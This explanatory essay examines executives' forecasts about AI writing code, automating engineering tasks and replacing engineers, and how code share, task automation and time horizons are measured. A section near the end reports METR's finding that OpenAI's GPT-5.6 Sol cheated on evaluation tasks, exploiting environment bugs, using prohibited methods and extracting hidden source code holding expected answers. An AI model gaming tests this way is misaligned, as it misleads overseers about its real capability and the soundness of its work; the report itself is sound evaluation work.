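# Code share, task automation and job replacement in forecasts about AI and software engineering

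## Four kinds of forecast about AI and programming

Forecasts about AI and software engineering are predictions of how much of the work of making software artificial intelligence will take over, and how soon. Most concern large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and code and can write code on request, and coding agents, which give such a model tools to run the code, read the error messages and try again. Since late 2024, the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Salesforce, among others, have made such forecasts in interviews, at conferences and on investor calls.

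Forecasts about AI and programming sound similar but concern four different quantities: how much of the code AI writes, how much of engineers' work it completes, how it ranks against the best human programmers, and how many engineers employers need. Someone can be right about one and badly wrong about another.

### How software gets made

Suppose the customers of an online shop want to sort their past orders by price. Somebody writes this down as a request. An engineer works out what should happen, including where refunded orders should go, finds the right place in the existing program, writes the code, and tests it by trying it out and by running small programs that check the big one. A colleague reviews the change and may send it back. Once the colleague is satisfied, the engineer merges the change into the version that the whole team shares. The team then deploys that version, which means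 putting it on the machines that customers use.

Engineers keep a project's files and the history of every change to them in a repository. A commit is a saved set of changes in that history, with an author, a date and a short explanation. A pull request is a proposal to merge one or more commits into the shared version, and engineers usually review the changes there. *Merged code* is code that a team has accepted into a repository that others use or that the team may deploy. A lot of code is never merged, because people and AI systems both write drafts that get thrown away.

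People count software work in all of these units, and the units don't convert into one another. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, counts in pull requests. In a post that Fortune (2026) quoted in January, he said he had shipped 22 of them in one day and 27 the day before, "each one 100% written by Claude". But a pull request can be anything from a spelling correction to a replacement for half a program, and the count leaves out any time Cherny spent deciding what to ask for.

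### Four forecasts in their own words

In *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a March 2025 event at the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic's chief executive said that we were not far from a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He expected this "in three to six months", with a programmer still deciding on the design. This is a forecast of *code share*, the fraction of a stated body of code that AI produced over a stated period.

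Amodei gave a date and a percentage but did not say which code he meant. He might have meant code at Anthropic, at companies that use its models, or everywhere, and he might have been counting only merged code or everything the model generated. The firms, teams, repositories or workers that a forecast covers are its *population*, and here the listener had to supply one. Fore (2025), in *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, did so by adding the word "all" and reporting the forecast as 90% of "all the code produced".

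Ten months later, at Davos on 20 January 2026, Amodei made a different kind of forecast. He said that "we might be six to 12 months away" from a model doing "most, maybe all of what SWEs [software engineers] do end to end". The quotations come from the World Economic Forum transcript, which speech-recognition software produced, and the date comes from IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Coding Profession Could Disappear Within a Year*.

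The Davos forecast is about engineering work rather than code. An *end-to-end task* is a piece of engineering work from the request to the accepted result, including setup, testing and revision. *Task automation* means that AI completes such tasks to an accepted standard with a stated amount of human help. In the shop example, an AI system could write every line of the sorting feature while a person still settled the question about refunds, ran the tests and answered the reviewer. The code share would be 100%, but the person would still have done a good part of the task. Amodei made this distinction himself just before the forecast, when he described engineers at Anthropic who no longer write code but edit what the model writes and "do the things around it". For the forecast to come true, the model must also do most of that surrounding work.

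Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, made a forecast of the third kind in a talk at the University of Tokyo on 3 February 2025. It concerned competitive programming, a sport in which people solve short, exactly specified puzzles against the clock. He said that OpenAI's first reasoning model (a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers) had ranked around millionth in the world, a later one had reached the top 10,000, the model o3 was 175th, and an internal system was about 50th. He then predicted that "maybe we'll hit number one by the end of this year". Listeners transcribed these words from a clip. The university's own account, *Dialogue at UTokyo GlobE #14* (2025), gives the date and the general topics but not the remark.

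Altman was forecasting *outperformance*, meaning that AI scores higher than named human engineers on a stated contest, test or set of tasks. Here the humans are whoever leads the ranking. Such contests don't involve maintaining an old program, talking to a customer or waiting for a reviewer. Altman seems to have distinguished doing well in contests from doing this other work, since according to the same transcription he also said that a lot of research remained before OpenAI would have a coding agent.

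The fourth kind of forecast concerns employment. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the business-software company Salesforce, worded his in three ways within about three months. In 20VC's *Marc Benioff, Salesforce Founder* (2024), a podcast episode of 9 December, he said: "We're not adding any more software engineers next year". Martin (2024) quoted the remark in *Salesforce Will Hire No More Software Engineers in 2025, Says Marc Benioff*. By January he was less sure, and said Salesforce was "seriously debating" the matter in an interview covered by ITPro's *‘Maybe we aren't going to hire anybody this year’*. On 26 February 2025 he dropped the "maybe" and told investors, "We're not going to hire any new engineers this year", according to MarketBeat's *Salesforce Q4 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*.

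Adding no engineers and hiring none are slightly different forecasts. A company that adds no engineers can still replace those who leave, but one that hires none shrinks whenever somebody quits. "This year" is also ambiguous. TechRadar's *Salesforce CEO says no plans to hire more engineers* took it to mean 2025, but Benioff was speaking on a call about results and guidance at the start of Salesforce's fiscal year 2026, so he could have meant that instead. He probably intended neither distinction, but anyone checking his forecast would have to choose a meaning for each phrase.

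Benioff's reason was a 30% rise in engineering productivity, which is a claim about *speed-up*: how much more useful output a team gets from the same working time because of AI. A speed-up could reduce hiring. In a hypothetical company where 100 engineers now produce what 130 used to, the company can skip 30 hires it would otherwise have made if it wants exactly that much software. This counts as *job replacement*, which means that employers need fewer engineers than they otherwise would because AI does the work, even though the company has dismissed nobody and no AI system has taken over any one person's job. If the company wants more software than that, it would still make some or all of the 30 hires.

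Job replacement is measured against what would otherwise have happened, so it differs from *headcount*, the number of engineers a company employs, whatever the cause of any change. ITPro's *‘They’re more productive than ever’* reported that Benioff called his engineering headcount "mostly flat" in January 2026 and offered AI as the explanation. He does not equate forgoing hires with having AI that can do an engineer's job. In ITPro's *Marc Benioff thinks AI isn't quite ready to replace software engineers*, also from 2026, he still held that AI was nowhere near able to replace them.

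### One remark, several forecasts

A speaker can make more than one kind of forecast at once. In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, told the podcaster Joe Rogan that Meta and other companies would, probably in 2025, have "an AI that can effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer" and write code. He added that, over time, "a lot of the code in our apps" would be "built by AI engineers instead of people engineers" (both quoted in Fortune, 2025).

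Zuckerberg's remark involves all four quantities. "A lot of the code" is a code share without a number. "Be a sort of mid-level engineer" is task automation if it means doing the work such an engineer does in a week. But "mid-level" is also a rank, so the phrase can equally mean that the AI would match a human of middling ability on some test, which is outperformance with a lower standard. Zuckerberg moved towards this second meaning on an earnings call the same month, when he spoke, as quoted by Fore, of an agent with the "coding and problem-solving abilities of around a good mid-level engineer". One can test those abilities without giving the agent a job. "Instead of people engineers" sounds like job replacement, but it would also be true at a company where AI built the apps and every engineer stayed on to do something else.

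Zuckerberg predicted an AI mid-level engineer for 2025, but said only that AI engineers would build apps "over time". Sportskeeda printed the whole remark as one running sentence and summarised it as a statement that big corporations would replace a handful of their employees with AI "this year". That summary takes the date from the first half of the remark and applies it to a strong reading of the second half.

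### Amodei's five steps

Amodei has complained that this happens to him. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that AI was already "almost there" for software engineering. Patel asked by what metric, and pointed out that compilers already "write all the lines of software". Compilers translate the code engineers write into instructions a processor can run, so if one counts those instructions, machines have been writing nearly all software for decades. Patel wanted to know how large the productivity gain was.

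Amodei agreed with him. People had heard the forecast about 90% of the code as a forecast that the world would not need 90% of its software engineers, he said, and "those things are worlds apart". Between them he laid out a spectrum:

1. The model writes 90% of the code.
2. The model writes 100% of the code.
3. The model does 90% of engineers' end-to-end tasks, which include compiling, setting up computers and environments, testing features and writing memos.
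4. The model does 100% of today's engineering tasks.
5. Demand for software engineers is 90% lower.

The first two steps are code shares. Amodei called the first "a very weak criterion" and said that going from 90% to 100% makes a big difference to productivity. He did not explain why, but presumably a person who writes the last tenth of the code has to follow the other nine tenths closely enough to fill the gap. Some of this work seems to remain even at the second step. *‘It’s going to be painful for a lot of people’* (Munis, 2026) reports that Cherny had not edited a line by hand since November but still checked the code, because it has to be correct and safe.

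Steps three and four are task automation. The word "today's" in the fourth fixes the list of tasks at a certain date. Engineers can meanwhile find new work that is not on the list, such as managing the models, which Amodei describes as "higher-level things". So he could say that the fourth step does not put engineers out of a job. Only the fifth step is about jobs. Amodei thinks it will happen but gave no date for it, although earlier in the same conversation he gave "one or two years" for end-to-end coding.

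He has grounds for his complaint about how people heard him. Fore introduced the 90 percent forecast as one that "could kill thousands of jobs", then contrasted it with the view of IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, that AI would write more like 20–30% of the code. The two executives disagreed about code share, but the article was about employment. After Davos, *Anthropic CEO Says AI Could Replace Software Engineers* (Small, 2026) turned a forecast about tasks into the belief that engineers "may soon be an extinct species". Munis used the same image for Cherny's forecast that the *title* "software engineer" would start to go away during 2026, in favour of "builder". Cherny also expected that everyone would code by then, which is hard to reconcile with extinction.

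Still, the reporters had a basis for connecting the 90 percent figure to jobs. Amodei gave it as part of his answer when the moderator at the Council on Foreign Relations asked him about jobs.

Amodei's five steps also leave out outperformance, and it is not obvious where it would fit. A model could win every programming contest and still fall short of the third step because a person had to set up its environment and manage its pull requests. A model could also handle most of a company's routine requests without ranking near the top in contests. Altman's "number one" therefore has no fixed place on the spectrum.

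## Code share: what fraction of code AI writes

Code share is the amount of code AI writes divided by the total amount of code. Published figures differ mainly because people count different things as AI-written code or as total code.

Suppose that in one week a firm merges 6,000 lines of code that AI wrote and 4,000 that its engineers wrote. That week, AI also writes 30,000 lines of throwaway scripts, which someone runs once to rename files or draw a chart, and the engineers write 500 lines of them. The merged code arrives in 100 commits, 95 of which contain some AI code.

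| What the firm counts | AI | Total | Code share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged lines | 6,000 | 10,000 | 60% |
| All useful lines, scripts included | 36,000 | 40,500 | 89% |
| Commits with any AI code | 95 | 100 | 95% |

The firm could truthfully announce any of these percentages. The share of commits is the easiest to inflate, because a commit counts toward it if AI wrote even one line. If AI had written just two lines in each of those 95 commits, the firm could still report 95%, although AI's share of merged lines would be about 2%.

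Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks most people who hear a figure for AI's share of code take it to mean something close to merged code. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, he says he would ideally also count some code that engineers don't usually merge, but that this would be hard to measure. He excludes code that models write during their own training, which at an AI company could easily exceed all other code. The choice of which code to count makes a large difference. In late 2025, he estimated that AI wrote something like 50% of merged lines at Anthropic, but probably closer to 90% of all useful code.

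AI's share also depends on how the firm credits lines that both AI and an engineer worked on. Suppose engineers rewrote 1,500 of the 6,000 AI lines before merging them. AI's share of merged lines is still 60% if the firm credits whoever wrote the first draft, but 45% if it credits whoever changed the line last. Code from older tools can also change the share. If 2,000 of the 4,000 "human" lines came from a tool that produces repetitive code by fixed rules, leaving them out because nobody typed them raises the original 60% to 75%.

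Code share can also rise without engineers writing less. If engineers keep merging 4,000 lines of their own code a week while AI's merged lines grow from 6,000 to 36,000 a week, AI's share rises from 60% to 90%.

### How companies arrive at their percentages

Google's engineers have published their formula for calculating AI's share of new code, and they have changed it. They use logs from the editor Google's programmers write code in, which record what people type and which AI suggestions they accept. In 2022, Google Research's *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* reported that 2.6% of new code came from accepted suggestions. Chandra and Tabachnyk (2024), in *AI in software engineering at Google*, reported 50%. They divided the number of characters in accepted AI suggestions by the total of those characters and the ones people typed, excluding copied and pasted text.

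In *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features*, Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues (2026) include pasted characters in the denominator, except for whole-file pastes and pastes of 1,000 characters or more. This gave a code share of 28.7% over four weeks in March 2025. For the same engineers and weeks, the 2024 formula, which leaves out pastes, gave 70.6%, up from half previously. The two percentages imply that about 29% of the counted characters came from accepted suggestions, 12% from typing and 59% from pasting.

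Both formulas count a suggestion when the engineer accepts it. If she then deletes half of it and types something else, the whole suggestion still counts as AI-written, and her replacement counts as typing. The share also depends on how the editor presents suggestions. It rose by 41% in relative terms when Tabachnyk and colleagues changed the software to reuse earlier model responses, which made suggestions arrive faster and flicker less.

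These figures differ from the acceptance rate, which is the fraction of displayed suggestions that engineers accept. In 2022 Google's programmers accepted 25% of suggestions, ten times the share of code that came from suggestions.

It is less clear what the figures from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, measure. In October 2024 the company said that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code (McKenna 2024, *Over 25% of Google's code is now written by AI*), less than five months after its engineers had published a figure of 50%. The share is very unlikely to have halved in that time, so the two figures must count different things. Including pastes in the denominator would explain the gap, and the 28.7% from the following March fits, but Tabachnyk and colleagues don't link their measure to Pichai's figure. Google said that engineers had "reviewed and accepted" the code. The Pragmatic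 Engineer's *The Pulse #113* describes that phrase as more interesting than the percentage because it meant that people still checked all of the code.

By 2026 Google's figure had reached 75%, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. Google's engineers designed their published formulas for autocomplete, where a person accepts one suggestion at a time. A coding agent changes whole files by itself, so the 75% was probably calculated at least partly in another way. If so, some of the rise from 25% to 75% may come from the change in method, and outsiders can't tell how much.

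Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave a vaguer figure in April 2025, saying that AI had written 20% to 30% of the code in some projects, according to TechSpot. The range covers only those projects, which he didn't list, so it doesn't give a share for Microsoft as a whole. Around the same time, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, predicted that AI would generate 95% of code within five years, but it is unclear whose code he meant, as with Amodei's 90%.

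Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before Claude Code was released in February 2025. The figure is the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic's records can attribute to Claude. The company considers it conservative because those records have gaps and because the lines not credited to Claude include code that conventional tools generated automatically. Anthropic says the figure its leaders have given in public, 90% or more, is higher because it included scripts and experimental code.

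Anthropic's two figures therefore differ for much the same reason as the invented firm's 60% and 89%. Anthropic doesn't explain how it credits a line that Claude drafted and an engineer rewrote, which might lower the 80%. It also sells Claude and did the counting itself. Even so, readers can tell what the figure covers, which they can't do with Pichai's or Nadella's. Anthropic engineers who claim that Claude writes 100% of their code are counting only their own work, so they could well be right too.

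### Estimates for public code

Outside researchers can't see a company's editor logs, so they rely on public code, most of it on GitHub, the largest website for hosting repositories. They have to infer whether a person or AI wrote it, either from the code itself or from traces that AI tools leave behind.

In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories, to recognise AI-written Python functions from the code itself. A function is a self-contained block of code that does one job. Most of their human-written examples came from 2018, before capable AI models existed. To get AI-written examples, they asked one language model to describe each human-written function in English and a second to write a function from that description. The two sets of functions therefore did similar jobs, so the classifier had to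 learn differences in style.

Daniotti and colleagues published the final version in *Science* in January 2026. They applied the classifier to 5 million functions by about 100,000 developers in the United States and 60,000 in five other countries. They estimated that by the end of 2024, AI was writing about 29% of Python functions in the United States, 23% or 24% in Germany and France, and 20% in India. The estimates for Russia and China were lower, at 15.4% and 11.7% in the 2025 version. American developers who were new to GitHub used AI for 37% of their code, and the most experienced for 27%.

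No classifier of this kind is perfect. The researchers report a score of 0.96 on a standard test of accuracy, which means that if one picked an AI function and a human function at random, the classifier would rate the AI one as more likely to be AI about 96% of the time. To turn its verdicts into a code share, they correct for both kinds of error:

estimated share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

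Suppose the classifier flags 32% of functions as AI-written, and in tests it catches 95% of AI functions and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. The estimated AI share is then (32 − 5) ÷ (95 − 5), or 30%. If it caught only 75% of AI functions in real repositories, the same 32% would mean a share of about 39%. The estimate therefore depends on the error rates, which the researchers measured on examples they made themselves. They also checked the classifier on code from newer models and from real conversations with models, and found that it still worked, but somewhat less accurately.

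The study also counts only functions in which a commit changed more than 80% of the lines, so it leaves out small fixes to existing code. The training examples were written entirely by humans or entirely by AI, so a function that a person half rewrote has to be classified as one or the other. The data end in December 2024, two months before Claude Code came out, so they mostly cover code written with chatbots and autocomplete.

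Daniotti and colleagues called their 30% "remarkably similar" to the figures Microsoft and Google claimed for themselves, and in the final version they treat the match as a reason to trust the result beyond open-source Python. I would not put much weight on it, because Nadella was talking about only some projects and Google's 28.7% becomes 70.6% if pastes are left out. The researchers' own institute, Complexity Science Hub, generalized further in the headline of its press release, *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code*, which mentions neither Python nor open source.

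The available estimates for 2026 are based on traces that AI agents leave in commits. Some agents commit code under their own accounts, and others add a line at the end of the commit message that names the agent as co-author. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) counts such declarations in 5,682 GitHub repositories behind the packages (reusable pieces of software) that other programs depend on most. In the first half of 2026, 4.13% of commits in these repositories had one.

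Stephen O'Grady of the analyst firm RedMonk had looked at fifteen large projects over the same months and found less than 1%. Most of the difference comes from the choice of projects. O'Grady searched for fewer kinds of declaration, but even with his narrower search, the share is 0.54% in his projects and 3.57% in the critical packages. One company can also dominate a category. Among packages for Microsoft's .NET platform, the share over a year was 6.84%, but only 0.88% without the repositories of Microsoft and its related organisations.

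In the same count, the share was 2.93% over the year to the end of July 2026, but it rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026, so the annual average is far from the share at either end of the year. The average also doesn't describe a typical project, because only 687 of the 3,533 repositories with any activity had at least one declared AI commit, and ten repositories supplied 40.8% of those commits.

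Other counts have risen steeply as well. AI Focus' *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (2026) puts Claude Code at 0.7% of public GitHub commits in a week of September 2025 and 4.5% in a week of March 2026. In a million open-source repositories, the share of pull requests with an AI agent as co-author rose from 2% in October 2025 to 10% in May 2026, according to AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026). A general increase in people labelling their AI code is an unlikely explanation, because in the critical packages the jump in February and March came almost entirely from Claude Code's labels, while those of other tools barely changed.

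All of these percentages are minimums, because a lot of AI code carries no label. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for several kinds of trace at once. It found 850,157 commits by Claude Code in the data up to October 2025. Searching only for the agent's own account, as many earlier studies did, would have found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. The popular AI editor Cursor left no trace in the 2024 commits it examined, although 28,909 projects contained a Cursor settings file.

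Khosravani and Mockus also compared their commit counts with a separate census of pull requests. OpenAI's agent Codex ranked first by pull requests but was almost absent from commits, and the reverse was true of Claude Code. So even which agent writes the most public code depends on whether commits or pull requests are counted.

The 2026 figures of around 5% therefore don't show a fall from the 29% that Daniotti and colleagues found for 2024. Their classifier can detect a function copied from a chatbot, which a search for labels misses. The figures also cover different populations and use different units. The true share for all public code in 2026 is probably well above 5%, but I don't think anyone can currently say by how much.

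Some studies count projects instead of code, which produces much higher numbers. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, 2026) found traces of coding agents in 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects. A follow-up, *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), found traces in 72% to 76% of about 13,000 projects started since the end of August 2025, compared with 26% to 33% of the older projects by then. A single settings file for an agent is enough for a project to count, so these figures are compatible with almost any code share.

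Robbes and colleagues also measured commits. The median share of AI-assisted commits was close to 30% in the new projects and 10% in the old ones. These medians apparently cover only projects with at least one such commit, since about 44% of the new projects had none. Many of the new projects are themselves tools for AI agents, and their makers presumably use agents more than most people do. The gap is still large, so an estimate for public code depends heavily on how many new projects are in the sample.

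### Autocomplete, dictation, copying and compilers

Code share measures who produced the text of the code, regardless of who had the idea. If an engineer types the start of a line and accepts an AI suggestion for the rest, the characters she typed count as hers and the rest count as AI's, even if she already knew exactly what she was going to type. In March 2025, the average accepted suggestion at Google was 62 characters long, about one line of code.

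The same rule covers an engineer who explains in detail what she wants. Amodei assumed this in his original forecast, since he expected the programmer to keep specifying what the app should do. But the rule becomes silly if the engineer dictates every symbol to speech-recognition software, because AI then literally produces the text but chooses none of it. It seems sensible to credit AI only when the instructions left it something to choose. That boundary is blurry, but I doubt enough people dictate code symbol by symbol to affect anyone's figures.

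Copied code can distort the ratio far more. Suppose the invented firm needs a library, a ready-made collection of code written by outsiders, and copies all 50,000 lines of it into its repository. If an agent does the copying and gets the credit, AI's share of the week's merged lines jumps from 60% to 93%. If an engineer does it, the share falls to 10%. Nobody at the firm wrote those lines, so it is best to leave them out of both the numerator and the denominator. Google's newer formula does something like this by limiting large pastes. Shorter pastes are still hard to classify because people often adjust what they paste, and AI does too. In 2024, Chandra and Tabachnyk attributed about 2% of the code in Google's editor to an AI feature that adapts pasted code to its surroundings.

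The compilers that Patel brought up with Amodei produce processor instructions. If those counted as "code", a forecast of 90% would already have been true when it was made. A compiler isn't AI in the relevant sense, but the comparison shows that a definition has to specify which layer of code it covers. The published figures cover source code, the version that engineers read, change and keep in the repository.

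Like a compiler, a coding agent translates what a person wrote into something more detailed, but it has to decide much more along the way. A compiler follows fixed rules, and the source code already determines what the program will do. A request to let customers sort their orders by price leaves much of the program's behavior unspecified, including what happens to refunded orders, and the model fills in the rest. This is why engineers review an agent's code but almost never read a compiler's output.

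The difference could shrink if engineers stopped reading the code and kept only their written requests, and an agent rebuilt the program from those requests whenever the engineers wanted a change. The requests would then be the new source code, and code share would depend on who wrote them.

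## Task automation: what it means for AI to do an engineer's tasks

To say what percentage of engineers' end-to-end tasks AI has automated, a forecaster has to decide how to divide the work into tasks; whether to count tasks equally or weight them by hours or value; how much human help to allow; how reliably the AI must succeed; and who judges whether the result is acceptable. Amodei specified almost none of this in his Davos forecast about "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do.

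### Which tasks count, and for how much

Suppose a team has 100 tasks. Ninety would take an engineer one hour each, and the other ten would take 13.5 hours each. If AI completes all the short tasks and none of the long ones, it has automated 90% of the tasks but only 40% of the work measured in hours (90 out of 225). Its share of the work's value could be almost anything, and might be tiny if one of the long tasks is building the checkout page through which the company earns its money.

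These have to be the hours an engineer would have needed without AI. If the team counted the hours its engineers actually worked, the ninety short tasks would count for almost nothing, and they would count for even less as the AI got better at them.

AI tends to complete shorter tasks first, so the percentage of tasks it can do usually overstates how much of the work it can do. In its January 2026 Economic Index report, which tracks how people use Claude at work, Anthropic found that Claude's success rate falls as tasks get longer. Anthropic therefore estimates how much of a job Claude covers by weighting each task by how often Claude succeeds at it and how important it is in the job.

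The percentage also depends on how the work is divided into tasks. Suppose AI did everything for the online shop's sorting feature except decide where refunded orders should go. If the whole feature counts as one task, the score is zero, because AI didn't complete it without help. If the team splits it into six tasks (settling the refund question, finding the right place in the program, writing the code, testing it, answering the reviewer and merging), AI completed five, or 83%.

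Economists usually take their tasks from O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 jobs in the US economy. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, argues that O\*NET's entries are far too broad for following AI research. One entry, "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", could describe almost anything an engineer does. Epoch AI drew up its own list of more than sixty tasks at AI companies, splitting a task whenever AI might plausibly automate its parts at very different times. This rule is sensible, but it requires guessing when AI will automate each part, which is what the list is supposed to measure.

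Others start from what people ask AI to do. Anthropic sorted about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, recorded between October 2025 and April 2026, into nine kinds of work. This gives a good picture of the work people give Claude, but it can't measure the share of an engineer's job that AI does, because the data leaves out work people never bring to Claude.

People also disagree about what an engineer's job includes. When Patel suggested to Amodei that part of being a software engineer is writing long memos about a grand vision, Amodei replied that this was the company's job, not the engineer's, though he did count writing design documents as part of the engineer's job. Excluding a duty in this way makes it easier for AI to meet the standard of doing "all of what engineers do".

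### How much help AI may have

Epoch AI rates each task on its list from 0 to 5, according to how the work is divided between AI and the person:

| Level | What AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Everything |
| 1 | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Works much as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives, and reviews everything |
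| 3, collaborates | Large chunks, under close direction | Makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4, leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5, autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

In September 2026, Anthropic used this scale for its R&D Automation Index, which tracks how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the index as a measure the public could follow over time. As of August, Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work is at level 3 or above, and Claude isn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

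AI has automated over 90%, 26% or roughly none of Anthropic's AI research, depending on how much human help the definition of automation allows. Headlines used the 26% figure, including The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. "Leads" is easy to misread, because on Epoch AI's scale a person still supervises the work, corrects its course and approves the result.

The index also covers AI research, which includes a lot of software engineering but also work such as choosing which experiments to run, so the index isn't a share of engineering tasks. Still, it is far below Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code, which was already above 80% in May. One reason may be that people still check the code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had become the bottleneck at the company.

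Anthropic's own models did the rating, using internal records such as Slack messages and other documents. Claude might rate its own work generously, but any rater would have trouble separating level 3 from level 4, because this requires judging whether the person's direction was "close" and whether the request was "high-level". Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective". Since more than 64% of the work is at level 3, drawing the line between the two levels slightly differently could change the 26% figure substantially.

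METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, got unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other AI developers. METR adds that much of this evidence could be read in several ways, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also quite uncertain about it.

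OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks that its research staff gave to agents involved at least one human intervention. The hours are an estimate of how long a person would have needed. Fortune (2026) instead described them as tasks that "took agents between four and eight hours", but an agent might finish an eight-hour human task in twenty minutes.

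The percentage of tasks that AI is said to automate depends heavily on whether tasks with human intervention count. Suppose agents succeed at 80 out of 100 tasks, but people stepped in on more than half of those successes. The agents then completed fewer than 40 alone, so a company could report 80% or "under 40%" from the same records. An intervention could be a single word of approval or an afternoon of debugging, and OpenAI's figure doesn't separate the two. The figure also relies on an AI classifier to judge which tasks succeeded, and it leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome.

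In the same post, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". This is compatible with all those interventions, because OpenAI defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks "under human direction". The definition sets a rough limit on how much help is allowed, so people can argue about whether OpenAI has met it.

Workers' own answers tend to be lower. In 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. Most used Claude frequently but said they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work to it, according to a summary of the study by the AI vendor OwnYourAI. The models have improved a lot since then, so the number is probably out of date. The question also set a very high standard, close to level 5, so people who answer it with a low number may well be getting help from AI all day.

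### How often AI has to succeed

An agent that completes a task today may fail at the same task tomorrow. METR deals with this by measuring a *time horizon*. It hired programmers to do a set of software tasks and timed them. One task, speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies, takes a human programmer about eight hours, according to Understanding AI. METR then gives the tasks to an AI model. The model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes in half of its attempts. The time horizon doesn't measure how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

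For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on its original set of tasks. The 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. Both numbers come from the same curve, which METR fits to the model's successes and failures. One can write it like this:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here *t* is the time a human needs for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *k* determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR's two numbers imply that *k* is about 0.58 for Opus 4.5, so its chance of success falls slowly. On this curve, the model would complete an eight-hour task about 43% of the time and a two-hour task about 63% of the time. It would reach 90% reliability only on tasks of about seven minutes or less.

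Opus 4.5 had automated two-hour programming tasks if the standard is a 50% success rate, but it was far from doing so at 80%. A forecaster would be badly mistaken to read "almost five hours" as the length of task that one can hand over without supervision.

The reliability an employer needs depends on how easy failures are to notice. If the new sorting button doesn't work, an engineer can have the agent try again, and a 50% success rate may save her a lot of time. But even 95% might be too low if the button works and the program charges some customers twice without showing an error, because someone then has to check every result. That checking is human help, so a forecast that allows no help requires a much higher success rate than one that lets an engineer review everything.

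### Who decides that the work is acceptable

A success rate also depends on what a person or program counts as a success. METR (2026) encountered this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On some tasks, the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods the task prohibited. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested on the same agent software.

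METR's estimate of the model's 50% horizon varies with how it scores the cheating attempts, even though the model's behaviour is the same. If METR counts them as failures, as it usually does, the estimate is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If it excludes them, the estimate is 71 hours, and the interval runs from 13 hours to 11,400, which is more than five years of full-time work. If it counts them as successes, the estimate is over 270 hours.

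The lowest estimate seems closest to what an employer would mean by automation, since employers don't want to pay for copied answers. But it may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do some of the tasks honestly even though it cheated on them. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It concluded from other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing ones.

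Automated tests can also give the wrong result for honest work. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real bug fixes from twelve popular Python repositories. Epoch AI describes it as mainly a test of whether a model can fix simple bugs. The model gets a description of a bug and changes the code, and automated tests then check whether the fix works.

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, which it had picked because models often failed them. At least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. The audit also found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data, which would raise scores, whereas the faulty tests would lower them. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer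 a good measure of coding ability.

OpenAI explains in another post on coding benchmarks that a repository's maintainers wrote the faulty tests to check one particular change in a pull request, often after a long discussion. If the discussion settled on a certain error message, a test may check for that exact message, and a model that never saw the discussion will fail even if its fix is correct.

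Tests can also be too lenient. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench repositories to review 296 AI-written pull requests, without telling them who or what had written the code. The pull requests came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers would not have merged about half of those that passed the tests. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, while others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the bug.

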